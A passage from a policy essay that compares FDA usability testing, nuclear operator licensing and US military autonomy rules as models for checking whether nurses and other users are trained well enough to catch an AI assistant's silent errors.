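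The participants' training has to resemble real users' training in content, format and delivery. If most real users would get no training, the participants shouldn't get any either. This stops a manufacturer from testing nurses after a two-day course with its best instructor and then selling the device with a ten-minute video. The test therefore evaluates the course and the device together.

The guidance also recommends a delay between training and testing, because people forget. About an hour may be enough in some cases, but a day or more is appropriate in others, particularly if forgetting could cause harm. Months may pass before a nurse first encounters a silent failure, so even a delay of a few days is comparatively short.

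Whether this test would expose the bad course depends on which tasks the manufacturer counts as critical. Responding to a sepsis alert would obviously count. Noticing sepsis when there is no alert is just as important to the patient, but the manufacturer might treat a missing alert as a matter of software accuracy and leave this task out of the test with nurses. Every nurse could then pass after training only on nominal behaviour. If the manufacturer included the task, the test would probably reveal the problem.

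#### What fifteen participants can show

The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If all 15 nurses catch a staged failure, the upper 95% limit on the group's miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%.

With the 20 dangerous recommendations a year in the earlier example, a miss rate of 18% would mean between three and four serious harms a year, and the hospital was prepared to accept only one. The FDA chose the number 15 for finding usability problems, citing research in which groups of that size found at least 90% of them in a piece of software. Fifteen nurses are enough to discover that the green tile is confusing, but not to show that nurses rarely miss a failure. The guidance also sets no pass mark. Manufacturers have to investigate each error or near miss and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

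The test also provides little evidence about the nurses on any particular ward, because the FDA regulates the device and not the hospital's course. A hospital could shorten the manufacturer's four-hour training to one hour, and the test results would no longer apply.

Some assistants are exempt from the process. US law doesn't treat decision-support software as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses a continuous signal to warn of an emergency wouldn't normally qualify, but a program that suggests diagnoses from written notes might. The physicians' trial in Pakistan casts doubt on the exemption's assumption that clinicians who can check the advice will do so.

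### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has the most developed system for showing that operators are competent. One reason is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor for over two hours, and part of its core melted. Regulators and the industry then greatly expanded training and the use of simulators.

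US rules now require plants to use a *systematic approach to training*, which has five parts. The plant analyses each job, derives learning objectives from the analysis, designs the training around those objectives, tests whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the training according to how people perform at work. The earlier COMBI table, which started from tasks and possible failures, was a small version of the first two parts.

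People who operate the reactor's controls also need a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They have to score at least 80% on a written examination and pass an operating test that includes a simulator. In the simulator, a crew deals with a series of instrument and equipment failures followed by a major emergency. Examiners identify the critical tasks beforehand, and an operator can fail by getting one wrong, even if the rest of the test goes well.

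A licence lasts six years, but operators have to pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination at least every two years. The rules also list the events they must practise during that time, including failures of nuclear instruments and of automatic control systems that affect the reactor's power. A plant therefore couldn't train its operators only on automation that works.

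The rules also require operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep a licence active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. Plants therefore don't have to choose their own thresholds, though these numbers don't measure how quickly operators forget.

#### Could a hospital copy it?

The bad course would fail at almost every step of this system. A job analysis would identify "notice deterioration without an alert" as a task, the nurses would practise it in a simulator, and an examiner would test them on a simulated case. If incident reports showed that nurses were still missing such cases, the hospital would have to change the course.

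But even this system doesn't establish a miss rate, because each operator faces only a few scenarios per test, far fewer than the 59 failures calculated earlier. The 80% pass mark for the written examination also appears to be a convention rather than a figure calculated from tolerable harm. The system's strength is that an outside body checks each operator on realistic failures every year.

Licensing control-room operators is expensive. Training for a first licence usually takes more than a year, and plants have full-scale simulators of their own control rooms. A plant may have several dozen licensed operators, whereas a large hospital has thousands of nurses, many of whom change wards or leave each year. Control-room software also changes slowly, and engineers know much more about how it can fail than hospital staff know about how a machine-learning model can fail. A hospital could still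 copy the cheaper parts, such as naming critical tasks, simulating them once a year, and using an examiner who doesn't work for the ward.

### Military systems

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the department doesn't seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 requirements appear to remain in force.

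Heads of the military services must certify that operators have received training in the system's capabilities and in the tactics for using it, so that they can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also establish and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference.

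The directive is more specific than the AI Act. It also defines failure broadly, to include faulty interaction between people and machines, deception by an enemy, and unanticipated situations. A course in which a weapon identifies every target correctly would hardly teach a crew its limitations under enemy interference. But an instructor could explain those limitations in a classroom without having the crew practise with a wrong identification. Certifying that a crew has received training also doesn't show what it can do.

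The requirement is stronger for autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Before the military first uses one, three senior officials must verify that the training and the design "have been demonstrated" to allow operators to exercise appropriate judgment. Someone therefore has to show, at least in principle, that the training works. But the directive doesn't define an appropriate level of judgment or specify how many crews have to demonstrate it, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

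#### Patriot and the senior review

The senior review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Systems that select targets themselves under an operator's supervision are also exempt if they defend a base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people. This second exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery protecting a base in automatic mode. So the directive's strongest training requirement would probably not apply to the kind of system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

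The exemption has a rationale, since these weapons have existed for decades and a crew under missile attack needs to respond fast. But responding fast also leaves the crew little time to notice an error. The general duty to certify operators would still apply to Patriot crews, and a strict military service could use it to require that simulator training include unannounced false identifications.

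The directive treats changes to software more strictly than changes in what operators need to know. After a weapon enters service, each new or revised operating state needs its own testing, as directed by the Pentagon's chief tester, while training needs only periodic review. It also assigns a senior official to oversee minimum thresholds for the autonomy's reliability, but doesn't mention a threshold for the people supervising it.

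Some AI assistants may fall outside the directive because it covers weapon systems, not general software. Language models can now help troops identify likely targets, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS doesn't establish that AI advice caused the mistake, but outdated data also misleads the ward assistant. CSIS proposes treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would extend the training rules to more of its users.

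The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain in detail what this judgment would look like. Putting the phrase into law would make it harder for a later administration to drop, but an instructor couldn't use it to judge whether a crew was ready.

### Flexible duties or a stated standard?

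None of these rules defines sufficient training by how many of an assistant's errors its users may miss. One defence of this omission is that no single limit could suit every assistant. Allowing users to miss at most 5% of errors might be sensible when the errors are dangerous oxygen suggestions. For a language model that drafts discharge letters, people would first have to agree on what counts as one error, and most errors might be harmless. A clinic with six nurses also couldn't run a test with 59 first failures, whatever the law required.

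Detailed rules also go out of date. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on military AI could be outdated within six months. If a regulator listed an assistant's kinds of failure today, the next version might fix some and introduce others. Hospitals would still have to train for the official list, and might neglect the failures their own nurses were seeing. A fixed test would also leak, and after a year or two everyone would know the answers.

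These are good arguments against writing one pass mark into law, but they don't justify having no standard. If the law requires only "appropriate" or "necessary" training, an inspector who sees the bad course has little basis for rejecting it. The course's weakness may become clear only after a patient has died and a court has to decide what the nurse should have noticed.

A vague duty can also discourage testing. A hospital that stages failures to test its nurses may end up with a record showing that 30% of them missed the failures, which a patient's lawyer could use against it. A hospital that doesn't test has only an attendance register and good quiz results, so it may look better in court despite being less careful, unless the law requires the test or gives some protection to hospitals that act on the results.

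A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That is reasonable, but an organisation that holds operators responsible for catching errors should, in fairness to them, have evidence that people with their training, workload and equipment can do so.

Regulators could set the method for choosing a pass mark and leave the figure to those who know the task. Where a silent failure could kill someone and the safety case depends on a user catching it, regulators could require the organisation to state how much harm it will tolerate, work out the pass mark from that, and test users on unannounced failures after a realistic delay. The organisation would also have to report how often users rejected correct advice. For the letter-drafting model, Article 4 would be enough.

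Manufacturers could do much of the testing. A sample of fifty-nine nurses from ten hospitals requires only about six from each, and a manufacturer could repeat the test after a major update. Each hospital would have to show that its course matched the one in the test and that its workload was no heavier than the test's. This would extend the FDA's approach to a larger sample and to failures that the device doesn't signal. In Europe, the delay to the high-risk duties leaves time to add such a test to the technical standards that support Article 14. The hospital's duty under Article 26 would need separate guidance.

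Regulators could at least refuse to accept unsupported claims about users. For example, a manufacturer might assume in its risk analysis that nurses will catch 80% of the assistant's dangerous suggestions. If it has no test evidence for that figure, the regulator could require the assistant to be safe enough even if nurses catch none. Nuclear regulators already do something similar. If a plant's safety analysis depends on operators acting within a certain time, the company running the plant has to show that they can.
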